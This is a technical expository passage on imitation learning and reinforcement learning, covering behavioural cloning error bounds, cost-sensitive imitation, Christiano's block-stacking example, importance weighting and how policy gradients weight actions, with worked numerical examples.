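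Training on prices is a problem known as *cost-sensitive classification*. An ordinary classifier learns from examples that each have one right answer, and every wrong answer counts as one mistake. In cost-sensitive classification each possible answer has its own cost, and the learner looks for the policy with the lowest total:

minimise Σᵢ Cᵢ(π(sᵢ))

Here Cᵢ(a) is the cost-to-go of action a in the i-th recorded situation. At the red light in the previous section, the costs would be 0 for braking, 0.1 for braking with the wipers on and 100 for driving through. Ordinary classification is the special case in which these costs are 0, 1 and 1.

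AggreVaTe usually observes the cost of only one action per situation. A simple solution is to train a network to predict the cost of any action in any situation, then choose the action with the lowest predicted cost. Ross and Bagnell show that with this method the guaranteed limit on lost return depends on the square root of the prediction error, so halving the limit requires cutting the error to a quarter. When the learner can minimise the costs directly, the limit is H times the average excess cost per decision. The recoverability constant does not appear in this limit because each error is already weighted by its cost.

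Collecting these costs takes many episodes, because an AggreVaTe episode provides only one, whereas a 100-step DAgger episode provides up to 100 labels. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and refining the result with AggreVaTe. They add that even a crude estimate, such as a very high cost for going off a cliff, may be enough to improve the policy, and a demonstrator could supply one without driving off the cliff.

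The loss assigned to an error also depends on the demonstrator's skill, not the learner's. Suppose a narrow cliff road takes the demonstrator 10 minutes and a safe road takes 15, but the learner cannot stay on the narrow one. At the fork, the demonstrator's cost-to-go is lower on the narrow road, so AggreVaTe can lead the learner to take it and fall off. As an alternative, Ross and Bagnell have the demonstrator drive up to the random step and the learner finish, so that the cost-to-go includes the learner's own falls. The lemma with the policies exchanged describes this arrangement, which Ross and Bagnell treat as a form of reinforcement learning. It works well only if the learner takes over in situations similar to those a good policy would reach.

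The same dependence can help the learner when the demonstrator is mediocre. If the demonstrator always drives through town, a learner that copies it takes 16 minutes to reach the station. AggreVaTe will sometimes try a left turn at the first junction and let the demonstrator finish from there. That trip takes 10 minutes, so the learner can adopt the left turn even though the demonstrator never made it.

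Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017), in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*, adapted the method to neural networks by following the gradient of the expected cost-to-go. They tested it on simulated robots and on a language task, working out the grammatical links between words. They report that it matched the demonstrator and sometimes outperformed a suboptimal one. It also learned faster than a reinforcement learning method, which had to discover by trial and error what AggreVaTeD could get from the demonstrator's action values. The comparison is best read as measuring how much those values help a learner that has them. A planner or an answer key can often supply them in a simulator or a labelled language task, but they are much harder to get from a human driver.

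### Small errors in continuous actions

The limits so far depend on how often the learner takes a different action from the demonstrator. That makes sense when the actions are left and right turns, or tokens. But a learner that predicts a steering angle will almost never match the demonstrator's angle exactly, so its error rate ε is close to 100% and the limit H²ε is not useful, even if every angle is off by only a thousandth of a degree.

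Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such small errors can grow exponentially even in a *stable* system, where the effect of any push dies away over time. They constructed problems that are stable both when left alone and under the demonstrator's control, and in which the learner can predict the demonstrator's actions accurately. On these problems, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy in use can grow in proportion to 1.05^H times its prediction error, where H is the number of steps, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200.

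The construction uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrator's records. The demonstrator never drifts sideways in either, so a learner can't tell from the records how to correct a drift, and the right correction in one system makes the drift worse in the other. In one version, a learner that matches the recorded behaviour still has to choose a number a, which sets its response to a sideways drift. Each step multiplies the drift by 1.2 + a in the first system and by a − 0.95 in the second. The drift shrinks in the first system only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in the second only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value works for both. With the best compromise, a = −0.125, the drift grows by 7.5% a step in either system, or about 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

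Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not copy the demonstrator. In simulations of a system built this way, random actions did better over time than every trained policy. Simchowitz and colleagues also found that the behavioural cloning policy's performance got worse during training while its prediction error on held-out demonstrations was still falling.

The result holds for any training method that learns only from the demonstrations and produces a policy of this simple kind, including methods that know the exact penalty for every recorded action. Knowing how bad each error is does not make up for missing information about the situations the learner itself reaches, which would have to come from DAgger or some other interaction with the system. If the system is unstable when left alone, the growth can be as fast as 2^H, and no policy avoids it without further interaction.

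These worst cases were built to be difficult, and they do not show how often real robots face anything similar. More complex policies also did better in the same simulations. One remedy was *action chunking*, in which the robot commits to several actions in a row before looking again. This avoided the exponential growth, and Simchowitz and colleagues attribute that success to the system settling by itself during each chunk. Chunking is already common in robot learning, usually for other stated reasons.

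Broader demonstrations also help. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that copying errors in plain behavioural cloning do not grow exponentially if the demonstrator can steady the system and the recorded situations are spread widely enough around its usual path. Small random disturbances during the demonstrations can produce that spread, because the recordings then include the demonstrator's corrections.

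## When the learner cannot copy everything

With policy C in the red-light example, the choice of objective made little difference because the learner could copy the demonstrator almost exactly. The number of demonstrations a learner needs to get that close depends partly on how much return a bad episode can lose, and some learners cannot get that close however many they see.

### A demonstrator within the learner's reach

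In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) worked out how fast the lost return shrinks when an exact copy is possible. The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation. The learner sees n complete episodes and picks the policy with the lowest log-loss from a finite set Π, which includes the demonstrator's own policy. The total reward in an episode lies between 0 and R.

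The proof compares the demonstrator's episodes with the learner's using the *squared Hellinger distance*:

D²(P, Q) = Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

Here x runs over all possible episodes. The distance is 0 when the two distributions agree and 2 when they have no episode in common. Unlike the KL divergence, it does not depend on the order of the distributions and is never infinite. If the demonstrator always makes the same trip and the learner makes that trip nine times in ten, D² is (1 − √0.9)² + 0.1, or about 0.103.

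Foster and colleagues show that the learner's lost return is at most 4R times this distance:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 4R × D²

A learner loses no return if it follows the demonstrator for the whole episode, and at most R if it departs, however many errors follow. The expected loss is therefore at most R times the probability of at least one departure.

That chance is the same whether one follows the demonstrator and asks at each junction what the learner would do, or follows the learner and asks what the demonstrator would do. Both are in the same situations until they first disagree. The learner reaches unfamiliar junctions only after that first departure, for which the calculation has already counted the full R.

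Finally, the squared Hellinger distance is at least a quarter of the chance of a departure, which gives the factor of 4.

Choosing the policy with the lowest log-loss also keeps D² small. Putting the two results together, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidates and δ is the accepted risk of drawing an unrepresentative set of demonstrations. With R = 1, a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 demonstrations, the limit is 8 × 17.5 / 1,000 = 0.14. A trillion candidates would raise it only to 0.25, and ten times as many demonstrations would cut it to a tenth.

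The horizon H does not appear in this formula, although the losses in the previous section grew with the square of H. Those calculations kept the error rate per step fixed as the trip got longer. Here the number of demonstrated trips is fixed, and these demonstrations limit the chance of making any error during a whole trip. For longer trips, the same limit implies a lower error rate per step.

The consequences of errors affect the limit through R, which is larger when the worst outcome is worse. In the red-light example, the worst trip loses 100.9, so the limit for 1,000 demonstrations is about 14 instead of 0.14. Lowering it to 0.14 would take about 100,000 demonstrations. R does not change the training procedure, but when R is larger, a developer needs more data to reach the same limit.

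R can also depend on the horizon. If each step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the limit grows in proportion to H. Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can improve on this for every set of candidates, even if it can query the demonstrator as DAgger does. DAgger still has an advantage when the learner needs a separate policy for each step. Each added step then multiplies the number of candidates, so ln|Π| grows with H and the limit for behavioural cloning is quadratic again.

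Like the limit H²ε, this result is not useful when the learner copies steering angles only approximately. D² is then 2, so the formula allows a loss of up to 8R, which is more than any learner could lose.

### Testing the prediction about long tasks

Foster and colleagues tested behavioural cloning on a simulated walking figure and the Atari game *Beamrider*, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. The demonstrators were networks trained by reinforcement learning. Each learner had the same design as its demonstrator but started from random values, so an exact copy was possible. They rescaled rewards so that the demonstrator's average return was about 1 at every horizon. For a given number of demonstrations, the learner's shortfall in return relative to the demonstrator was about the same at all horizons for the walker, and slightly smaller at long horizons for *Beamrider*. They suggest that longer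 episodes help in *Beamrider* because each one contains more records.

In two other tasks, the loss did grow with episode length. The increase was clear in a language task, where a small transformer had to close a string of brackets in the right order, and slight in a task that involved steering a car round obstacles on a grid. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complicated as the task gets longer. The size of the demonstrator networks' weights, a rough measure of complexity, grew a lot for the brackets and much less for the car. This fits their explanation, but two tasks provide only modest support.

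They also tracked the walker's prediction error during one training run. With log-loss, the error on unseen demonstrations was a good guide to the reward. With squared error, some policies had nearly the same prediction error but quite different rewards, much as in the driving studies described earlier.

### Demonstrators who vary

People rarely do the same thing every time. When the demonstrator acts partly at random, the guarantee weakens. The main term shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Its size depends on

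σ² = Σₜ E[(Q*(sₜ, π*(sₜ)) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ))²]

where aₜ is the action the demonstrator happened to take and Q*(sₜ, π*(sₜ)) is the average over the actions it might have taken. If the demonstrator varies only between equally good actions, such as writing "begins" or "starts", then σ² is zero and the faster rate returns, apart from a factor of ln n. If the variation affects the return, the learner needs many more demonstrations to match it.

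A learner may also not need to copy all of a demonstrator's variety. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two decisions, in which the demonstrator's first choice follows a very complicated random pattern. A learner with only recorded episodes has to learn the pattern. In one version, a learner using DAgger can ignore it and learn to recover at the second decision. In another, the learner succeeds quickly only if it can act for itself and receive the demonstrator's action values, as in AggreVaTe. Adding those values to the recorded episodes does not help, because the episodes still don't show what happens when the learner acts differently from the demonstrator.

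### When no candidate is exact

Most learners are misspecified to some degree, meaning that they cannot match the demonstrator exactly. A language model cannot represent everything that shaped the text on the web, and a small model trained on a large model's answers may lack the capacity to reproduce them. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) found that log-loss can then select a candidate much worse than the best one available. Even if the best candidate is within a squared Hellinger distance ε² of the demonstrator, the selected candidate's squared distance can be of order ε²H, capped at the maximum possible value, where H is the sequence length.

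Their proof uses an example with two candidates. To illustrate it with numbers, suppose every answer is 100 tokens long and one wrong token spoils it. A rare type makes up 0.1% of prompts, and a common type makes up 23%. Both candidates answer all other prompts perfectly.

| Candidate | Rare prompts | Common prompts | Log-loss per answer | Spoiled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | gives every correct token a probability of 0.1 | always right | 0.23 | 0.1% |
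| B | always right | gets the first token wrong one time in five | 0.05 | 4.6% |

B has the lower log-loss, even though it spoils 46 times as many answers as A. A's answers to rare prompts are almost certain to be wrong within a few tokens, and further wrong tokens make them no worse. But each of the 100 tokens still adds −ln 0.1 = 2.3 to the log-loss, for a total of 230 per answer. B's error adds only 0.22 per common prompt.

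With the same probabilities, log-loss favours A when answers are at most 22 tokens long and B when they are longer, although A still fails only on the rare prompts.

The damage has no limit if candidate policies can give a correct token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. One such token can add more to the log-loss than thousands of ordinary errors, so log-loss can rank a nearly perfect policy below a useless one. If the demonstrator is a model whose probabilities are available, Rohatgi and colleagues can prevent this by mixing a little of the demonstrator's probability into the learner's before taking the logarithm, but the damage still grows with H.

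### Why reweighting the steps is not enough

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that replacing log-loss with a different penalty at each step, or giving some steps more weight, cannot remove the problem in general. Their result covers any method that chooses the policy for one step at a time, using what the demonstrator does up to that step and the choices the method has already made. For every such method, there is a demonstrator for which the resulting squared distance is at least a constant times H times the best available, even with unlimited data.

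These methods have to settle early steps first, so they cannot take later steps into account. The best complete policy may need an early choice that fits what the learner will be able to do later.

The theorem uses a set of policies in which every step has its own parameters, so the weights don't affect which policy minimises the total loss. If that loss is w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … with positive weights, and each L depends on a different part of the policy, minimising the total means minimising each L separately.

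Real networks use the same parameters at every step, so improving one step can worsen another, and how errors are weighted affects the result. This is why reweighting the red light could change the choice between policies A and B in the earlier example. The theorem also describes a worst case in which the best policy's squared distance from the demonstrator is only 2⁻ᴴ. For H = 10 that is about 0.001, and for H = 100 it is far too small to matter even when multiplied by 100. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not predict how badly a particular model will do.

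A method that evaluates whole episodes can avoid the growth. Rohatgi and colleagues use the *ρ-estimator*, developed in statistics by Baraud and Birgé, which compares candidates in pairs. Each recorded answer adds a number between −1 and 1 to the comparison, however low a probability either candidate assigns it. In the example above, on average, the rare prompts contribute 0.001 against A and the common prompts 0.013 in its favour, so the method chooses A.

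The method is hard to compute because it has to find the candidate that does best against its strongest rival. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can come close to removing the growth with H, even for a simple class of language models. For models with only two possible tokens, they offer a compromise that learns K tokens at a time. This lowers the growth from H to H/K, but the computation needed rises steeply with K.

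Reinforcement learning with one score per answer also counts each spoiled answer once, so it would favour A in the table, provided somebody can mark the answers.

### Stacking blocks

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a simpler case in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks in 10 seconds, or it can fail in nearly the same way as the person.

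A teacher would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the person it is imitating never does that. The only thing both the robot and the person can do is fail. Christiano concludes that, under many natural definitions of the best imitation, the robot would fail every time.

His first definition is the probability that the person and the robot do the same thing in a given trial. That probability is 5% if the robot always fails, and only 0.25% if it fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly.

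He also names the KL divergence, without giving its direction. One direction, KL(person‖robot), is the one behavioural cloning minimises. It includes the term 0.95 × ln(0.95/0), because the robot has no chance of a fast success, so it is infinite whatever the robot does and cannot rank the robot's options.

The usual fix is to give the robot a small floor probability of a fast success, say 0.001. A robot that otherwise always fails then has a divergence of 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.001) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.999) = 6.36. A robot that fails 4.9% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly has a divergence of 6.51, so always failing scores slightly better. The person's fast successes add the same 6.51 in both cases because the robot cannot match them, so the difference comes from the 5% of trials in which the person failed.

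KL(robot‖person) favours failure more strongly. It is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does, but only ln(1/0.05) = 3.0 if the robot always fails. Even if the person stacked slowly once in 1,000 trials, the closest imitation would stack slowly about 2% of the time and fail the other 98%, keeping the person's ratio of slow successes to failures.

Christiano's third definition is how hard it is to tell the two apart, and here his claim depends on the measure. A judge who sees a single trial and guesses as well as possible will be right 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always fails or fails only 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly. The good robot and the useless one therefore score the same by this measure.

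All of these calculations compare results. Behavioural cloning usually compares movements, and a robot trained that way might fail for a different reason, by copying the person's fast movements and dropping the blocks. A reward of 1 for a standing pile avoids both problems, because a slow success earns 1 and a collapse earns 0.

Something similar could happen with text. Suppose an expert writes the answers to hard sums without showing working, and a small model can get them right only by writing out each step. Because the expert never writes out the steps, training the model with log-loss on the expert's answers would teach it to guess.

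### Spreading and concentrating

The two directions of KL divergence give the same result for the blocks, but they often favour different errors. KL(demonstrator‖learner) is large when the learner gives a low probability to something the demonstrator does, so a learner that minimises it spreads its probability to cover everything in the demonstrations, even if this means doing things the demonstrator never did. KL(learner‖demonstrator) is large when the learner does something the demonstrator almost never does, so a learner that minimises it concentrates on behaviour the demonstrator would show, but may leave out much of what the demonstrator does.

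A driver might pass an obstacle by steering 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half, give or take 2 degrees. The learner can represent only a single bell curve of steering angles.

| Learner's bell curve | KL(demonstrator‖learner) | KL(learner‖demonstrator) |
|---|---|---|
| Centred straight ahead, spread of 20 degrees | 1.6 | 18 |
| Centred on one side, spread of 2 degrees | 99 | 0.7 |

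Behavioural cloning fits the wide curve, whose most likely angle leads straight into the obstacle. With the other direction, the learner settles on one side and passes safely, but it has no information that the obstacle is dangerous. If the driver had taken a wrong exit half the time, the learner could just as easily settle on that exit.

KL(learner‖demonstrator) is also harder to use, because the learner has to generate actions and the demonstrator has to supply a probability for each one. A large model teaching a small one can supply these probabilities, but a recording of a person doesn't include them.

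A more flexible learner could represent both sides of the obstacle, which would remove the conflict. In the block-stacking example, neither greater flexibility nor a change of direction would help as long as the robot's arm is slow and the person never demonstrates slow stacking.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano thought the sensible response was to go back to maximising something. This could be a goal inferred from the person's behaviour, or a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce what the person intended. To avoid some of the risks of maximisation, he also proposed a procedure called *meeting halfway*, in which the person adapts to the robot.

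The procedure is a game with three players. In each round the person and the robot both do the task, and an evaluator, which is another trained system, tries to tell which was which. The robot tries to pass for the person, while the person tries to pass for the robot as far as possible while still always completing the task properly.

In the block-stacking example, the evaluator soon learns that fast successes come from the person. The person therefore slows down to 10 seconds, so the robot can now copy the person by stacking slowly. The robot can no longer pass for the person by failing, because the person now never fails.

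Christiano's condition for success is that the person and the learner can both do the task in a way the evaluator cannot tell apart. This may rule out much of what either can do alone. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, the procedure cannot teach the robot to move at all. The procedure also takes a lot of human effort, since the person has to understand what lets the evaluator distinguish them from the learner.

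Michael Cohen, another AI safety researcher, was not convinced by the original argument. He replied that good sequence prediction already minimises the divergence from the person's policy to the imitator's, so the imitator will learn everything the person does that it can learn. It might fail as the robot does if it has too few examples or predicts badly, but he saw that as a flaw in the predictor. In his view, wanting the robot simply to get the task done is wishing for a capable AI that is also safe. He thought meeting halfway would do no better than plain imitation.

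Cohen's reply works well when the obstacle is a lack of data or a poor learning method, both of which can improve, but it does not address physical limits. Even if the system predicted perfectly that the person would stack the blocks in 3 seconds, its arm would still need 10. For a system that only writes text, the argument depends on how often the model's limited capacity prevents an exact copy, as the slow arm does here. Christiano expected most realistic systems to fail to mimic people exactly in any rich domain. If he is right, the safety case for imitation cannot depend on exact copying.

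### Weights that fade during training

Giving some records more weight in the loss, as with the red light earlier, is called *importance weighting*. Its effect on small models that cannot fit all their data is well understood. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested it on large networks that can fit all of theirs. The weights affected the networks early in training, but the effect diminished with further training as long as a network could classify all its training examples correctly.

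A short calculation shows why. Suppose there are two actions, and the correct one's logit exceeds the other's by a margin m. The log-loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is close to e⁻ᵐ when m is large. A weight of w changes this to

w × e⁻ᵐ = e^−(m − ln w)

so a weight of 10 has the same effect as taking ln 10 = 2.3 off the margin. That is a big change when margins are around 1. But a network that already gets every record right can keep lowering its loss by raising all the margins together. Once they reach 50, a difference of 2.3 is less than 5%. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of the fading based on the solutions that gradient descent tends towards and on these margins.

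Weights have a lasting effect when the records conflict. If half the drivers turn left at a junction and half turn right, no policy can give every record a probability near 1. Tripling the weight on right turns moves the best probability of turning right from 0.5 to 0.75, and longer training does not undo this. Ordinary text contains many such conflicts because writers continue the same sentence in different ways.

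Some training techniques also preserve part of the effect. Byrd and Lipton found this for L2 regularisation, which penalises large values in the network and so stops the margins from growing freely, and for batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. They did not find it for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They considered regularisation an unsatisfactory solution because a developer cannot easily tell how much of it will produce the intended weighting. The driving and robot-arm policies that improved after rebalancing probably either did not fit their demonstrations perfectly or stopped training before the effect could fade.

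A network that fits all its training data can still make mistakes on new data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports a test with photographs of cats and dogs. Early in training, networks labelled more test images as dogs when dogs had a larger weight. The differences then shrank, and after many epochs (passes through the training data), networks trained with different weights agreed on images from outside the training set. A driving network that handles every recorded red light correctly could still miss one in fog, and if the same pattern holds, a weight of 100 on red lights would do little to prevent it.

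## How the policy gradient weights an action

Reinforcement learning also multiplies the gradient of each decision by a weight, but the learner makes these decisions itself, and the weight comes from the return that follows each one.

### Deriving the policy gradient

Write θ for the policy's adjustable numbers and ∇ for the gradient with respect to them. The expected return adds up every possible episode τ, with its probability p(τ) multiplied by its return R(τ):

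J(π) = Σ_τ p(τ) R(τ)

Changing θ changes how probable each episode is, but not what it earns, so ∇J = Σ_τ ∇p(τ) R(τ). There are far too many episodes to add up directly. Murphy turns the sum into an average that a learner can estimate by trying things, using the rule that ∇ln p = ∇p/p:

∇J = Σ_τ p(τ) ∇ln p(τ) R(τ) = E[∇ln p(τ) R(τ)]

The logarithm turns the episode's probability into a sum. The terms for what happens after each decision do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero and only the learner's own decisions remain:

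∇J = E[Σₜ ∇ln π(aₜ|sₜ) R(τ)]

Two changes make this less noisy without altering its average. A decision cannot affect rewards that came before it, so only later rewards need to count towards it. One can also subtract a *baseline*, which is any number that depends on the situation but not on the action. This is harmless because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero:

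Σₐ π(a|s) ∇ln π(a|s) = Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = 0

If the baseline is the policy's average return from that situation, what remains is the advantage:

∇J = E[Σₜ ∇ln π(aₜ|sₜ) A(sₜ,aₜ)]

At the first junction on the way to the station, the learner turns left with probability 0.75, and the advantage is +1.5 for left and −4.5 for right. A left turn raises the logit for left by 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. A right turn also raises it, by 4.5 × 0.75 = 3.375, because making right less probable makes left more probable. The average change over many trips is 0.75 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 3.375 = 1.125. Without the baseline, the multipliers would be the raw returns of −10 and −16, so a left turn would lower the logit for left by 2.5 and a right turn would raise it by 12. The average would still be 1.125, but the learner would need many more trips to estimate it well.

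Behavioural cloning follows a similar formula. Its updates move the policy along

E[Σₜ ∇ln π(aₜ|sₜ) × 1]

with the demonstrator choosing the actions. The factor ∇ln π is the same in both. They differ in who produced the decisions and in the multiplier, which is 1 for every demonstrated action and the advantage in the policy gradient. At the park, the advantages are zero, so the policy gradient does nothing, while log-loss still pushes with 0.25.

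### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

One can rewrite the supervised gradient so that it, too, is an average over the learner's own samples. Take a prompt x with a demonstrated answer y*, and let I(y) be 1 if y is that answer and 0 otherwise. Then

∇ln π(y*|x) = Σ_y π(y|x) × [I(y)/π(y|x)] × ∇ln π(y|x)

Every term on the right is zero except the one for y*, where the two probabilities cancel. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a policy gradient in which the demonstrated answer gets a reward of 1/π and every other answer gets zero.

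If the model gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 0.5, the implied reward is 2. At 0.01 it is 100, and at 0.0001 it is 10,000. This increase exactly offsets how rarely the model would produce the answer itself. All other answers have a reward of zero, whether they are dangerous or just correct in different words.

Jiang and colleagues also derive this identity and describe supervised fine-tuning as a special case of reinforcement learning. That is true of a single update but somewhat misleading about the objective. The implied reward changes whenever the policy changes, and its average is always π × 1/π = 1, so no policy scores higher than another. The identity holds only if one treats the reward as a constant while taking the gradient.

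### Probability times cost

The effect of the two multipliers is easiest to see with two actions, one right and one wrong. Let π be the probability of the right action and c the cost of the error. The expected return from this situation is the return of the right action minus (1 − π)c. Since the derivative of π with respect to the right action's logit is π(1 − π), the two methods push that logit up by

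log-loss: 1 − π

policy gradient: π(1 − π)c

| Probability of the right action | Cost of the error | Push from log-loss | Push from policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.0001 |

A developer can scale either column by changing the size of the updates, so only the ratios within a column matter. When the learner is right nine times in ten, the policy gradient pushes a thousand times as hard against the serious error as against the minor one, while log-loss pushes equally against both.

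The lower half of the table shows a weakness of reinforcement learning. Log-loss pushes about ten times harder when the learner is confidently wrong than when it is mostly right. The policy gradient pushes one-ninetieth as hard on the more serious error, because the learner hardly ever tries the right action. With small updates and the exact average gradient, log-loss needs about 2.6 times as many updates to raise the right action's probability to 0.5 from 0.001 as from 0.1, while the policy gradient needs about 76 times as many.

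PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common refinement, slows this down further. It reuses each batch of samples for several updates but, as Murphy explains, stops pushing an action's probability up once it has risen by a set fraction above its value at the start of the batch. If that fraction is 20%, an action that starts at a probability of 0.001 needs about 35 batches to pass 0.5, even if every batch includes it.

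With more than two actions, the average push on each logit is π(a|s) × A(s,a). In the notice about the meeting, the model gave "begins" a probability of 0.5, "starts" 0.4 and "ends" 0.1, and log-loss pushed the harmless "starts" down hardest. If the reward is instead 1 when the notice is true and 0 when it is false, the average reward is 0.9. The pushes are then +0.05 for "begins" and +0.04 for "starts", which are both true, and −0.09 for "ends", which is false.

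### What expected return leaves out

An average over the learner's own attempts also misses some errors, either because there are too few attempts or because of the objective itself.

If the right answer to a prompt has a probability of 0.001 and the model samples eight answers, there is a 0.8% chance that the right one is among them. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, split the gradient for a reward of 1 or 0 into the parts that come from correct and wrong answers. With p as the chance of a correct answer, their formula simplifies to

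∇J = p(1 − p) × (E[∇ln π | correct] − E[∇ln π | wrong])

This is the two-action formula with whole answers in place of actions and the cost term set to 1. What happens as p approaches zero has been called "gradient starvation". A demonstration avoids the problem by supplying the correct answer the model could not find. Jiang and colleagues describe several hybrid methods that use demonstrations this way. Some give the model the first part of an expert's solution and let it finish, which makes success more likely. Another alternates reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on the hardest questions.

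GRPO, which compares answers within a group, also gets no training signal when all the answers in a group score the same, because every advantage is then zero. With eight answers per group, this happens less than 1% of the time at a success rate of 50%, 43% of the time at 10% or 90%, and 92% of the time at 1% or 99%. Most of the training signal therefore comes from prompts of medium difficulty. A prompt that the model gets wrong once in a hundred tries rarely produces a useful group, even if the wrong answer would do great harm.

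GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If every error on one prompt lowers the reward by 100 and every error on another lowers it by 0.1, the spread is also 1,000 times as large on the first prompt, so the division cancels the difference. In a large group with two possible outcomes, the push becomes √(π(1 − π)), which is 0.3 at π = 0.9 for either penalty. GRPO still distinguishes a bad answer from a worse one on the same prompt, but across prompts it loses much of the information about how serious errors are, which is supposed to set reward-based training apart.

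An error that lowers the return by 100 once in 1,000 trips reduces the expected return by 0.1, the same as an error that lowers it by 0.1 on every trip. Maximising J(π) therefore gives equal priority to avoiding the rare disaster and the small, constant error. Anyone who cares more about avoiding the disaster has to give it a larger penalty or change the objective.

Sampling makes rare errors even harder to learn from. An error with a probability of 0.0001 per trip and a penalty of 10,000 lowers the expected return by 1, but a learner that practises for 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of never making it. Most batches don't contain the error, and the occasional batch that does produces an enormous update. In imitation learning, a record of the demonstrator acting correctly produces a tiny update each time it is used, whether or not the learner has ever made the error.

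### One score for a whole answer

When only the last token earns a reward, the later rewards are the same for every token in the answer, so with one baseline per prompt, all the tokens have the same multiplier. If a 200-token solution goes wrong at token 120, training penalises the 119 good tokens before it as heavily as the bad one. If the solution contains a mistake but reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake.

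The policy gradient separates words that affect the score from words that don't only over many answers. Suppose the notice has two choices of word, each with even odds: "begins" or "starts", and "Tuesday" or "Thursday". It scores 1 if it gives the right day, Tuesday, and 0 otherwise, so the multiplier is +0.5 for both chosen words when the day is right and −0.5 for both when it is wrong. An answer with "Tuesday" raises the logit of "Tuesday" by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. An answer with "Thursday" also raises it by 0.25, by making "Thursday" less probable. Every answer therefore improves the choice of day.

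The logit for "begins" goes up by 0.25 in half the answers and down by 0.25 in the other half, depending on which day happened to appear with which verb. The average of these random changes typically has a magnitude of about 0.09 over 8 answers and 0.009 over 800. A long answer contains hundreds of such choices, so each update mixes a few useful changes with many random ones.

A *critic* can sort them out sooner. This is a second network that learns to predict the return from any situation, which for text means the chance that an unfinished answer will turn out correct. Write V(s) for its prediction. The estimated advantage of a token is then the change in that prediction, plus any reward:

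δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the critic's prediction is 0.8 before the day and 0.05 after "Thursday", that token has a multiplier of −0.75, while the choice of verb has a multiplier near zero. These numbers are only as good as the critic. Murphy describes the usual compromise, *generalised advantage estimation*, which also counts later changes in the prediction, with shrinking weights:

Aₜ = δₜ + λAₜ₊₁

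With no discounting and λ = 0, the policy gradient weights each token only by the change in the critic's prediction at that token, which keeps noise low but includes the critic's errors. With λ = 1, the changes from that token onward add up to the final score minus V(sₜ), which is correct on average but as noisy, or nearly as noisy, as using no critic. GRPO has no critic, which avoids training a second network but again applies a single multiplier to the whole answer.

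Another option is to score each step of the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues note that this is often difficult or costly during training, and that many developers check only the final answer instead. They also describe a method that breaks an expert's solution into steps and rewards the model for matching them. This gives more detailed feedback, but it can penalise a valid step that the expert did not take, which is the problem that using rewards was meant to solve.

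### Comparing the two on changed rules

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning usually differ in both the source of the samples and the multiplier, so a simple comparison of the two methods cannot show which difference matters. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent comparison of this kind. In one task, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed a route through city streets, giving compass directions in training and using "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

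Both methods started from the same checkpoint of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, taken after some supervised fine-tuning, and used equal amounts of computation. The table shows percentage success rates under the changed rule, measured per problem for the cards and per step for the routes.

| Task | Starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
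| Cards, shown in images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Routes, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Routes, shown in images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning improved performance on the card task only slightly, whereas additional supervised fine-tuning badly damaged an ability the model already had. Both methods used only one rule in training, so reinforcement learning provided no extra information about how the rule might change. It may have done better because it changed the starting model less.

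The set-up also helped reinforcement learning somewhat, because a checking program flagged wrong answers and the model could try again. With ten checks per problem, reinforcement learning improved performance on the changed card rule by 5.99 percentage points, compared with 0.48 points with one check and the same total computation. Reinforcement learning also depended on imitation. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, the model's answers rambled so much that nothing could be extracted to reward, and every run failed. When they started from a heavily fine-tuned checkpoint, reinforcement learning could not restore the flexibility that fine-tuning had removed.

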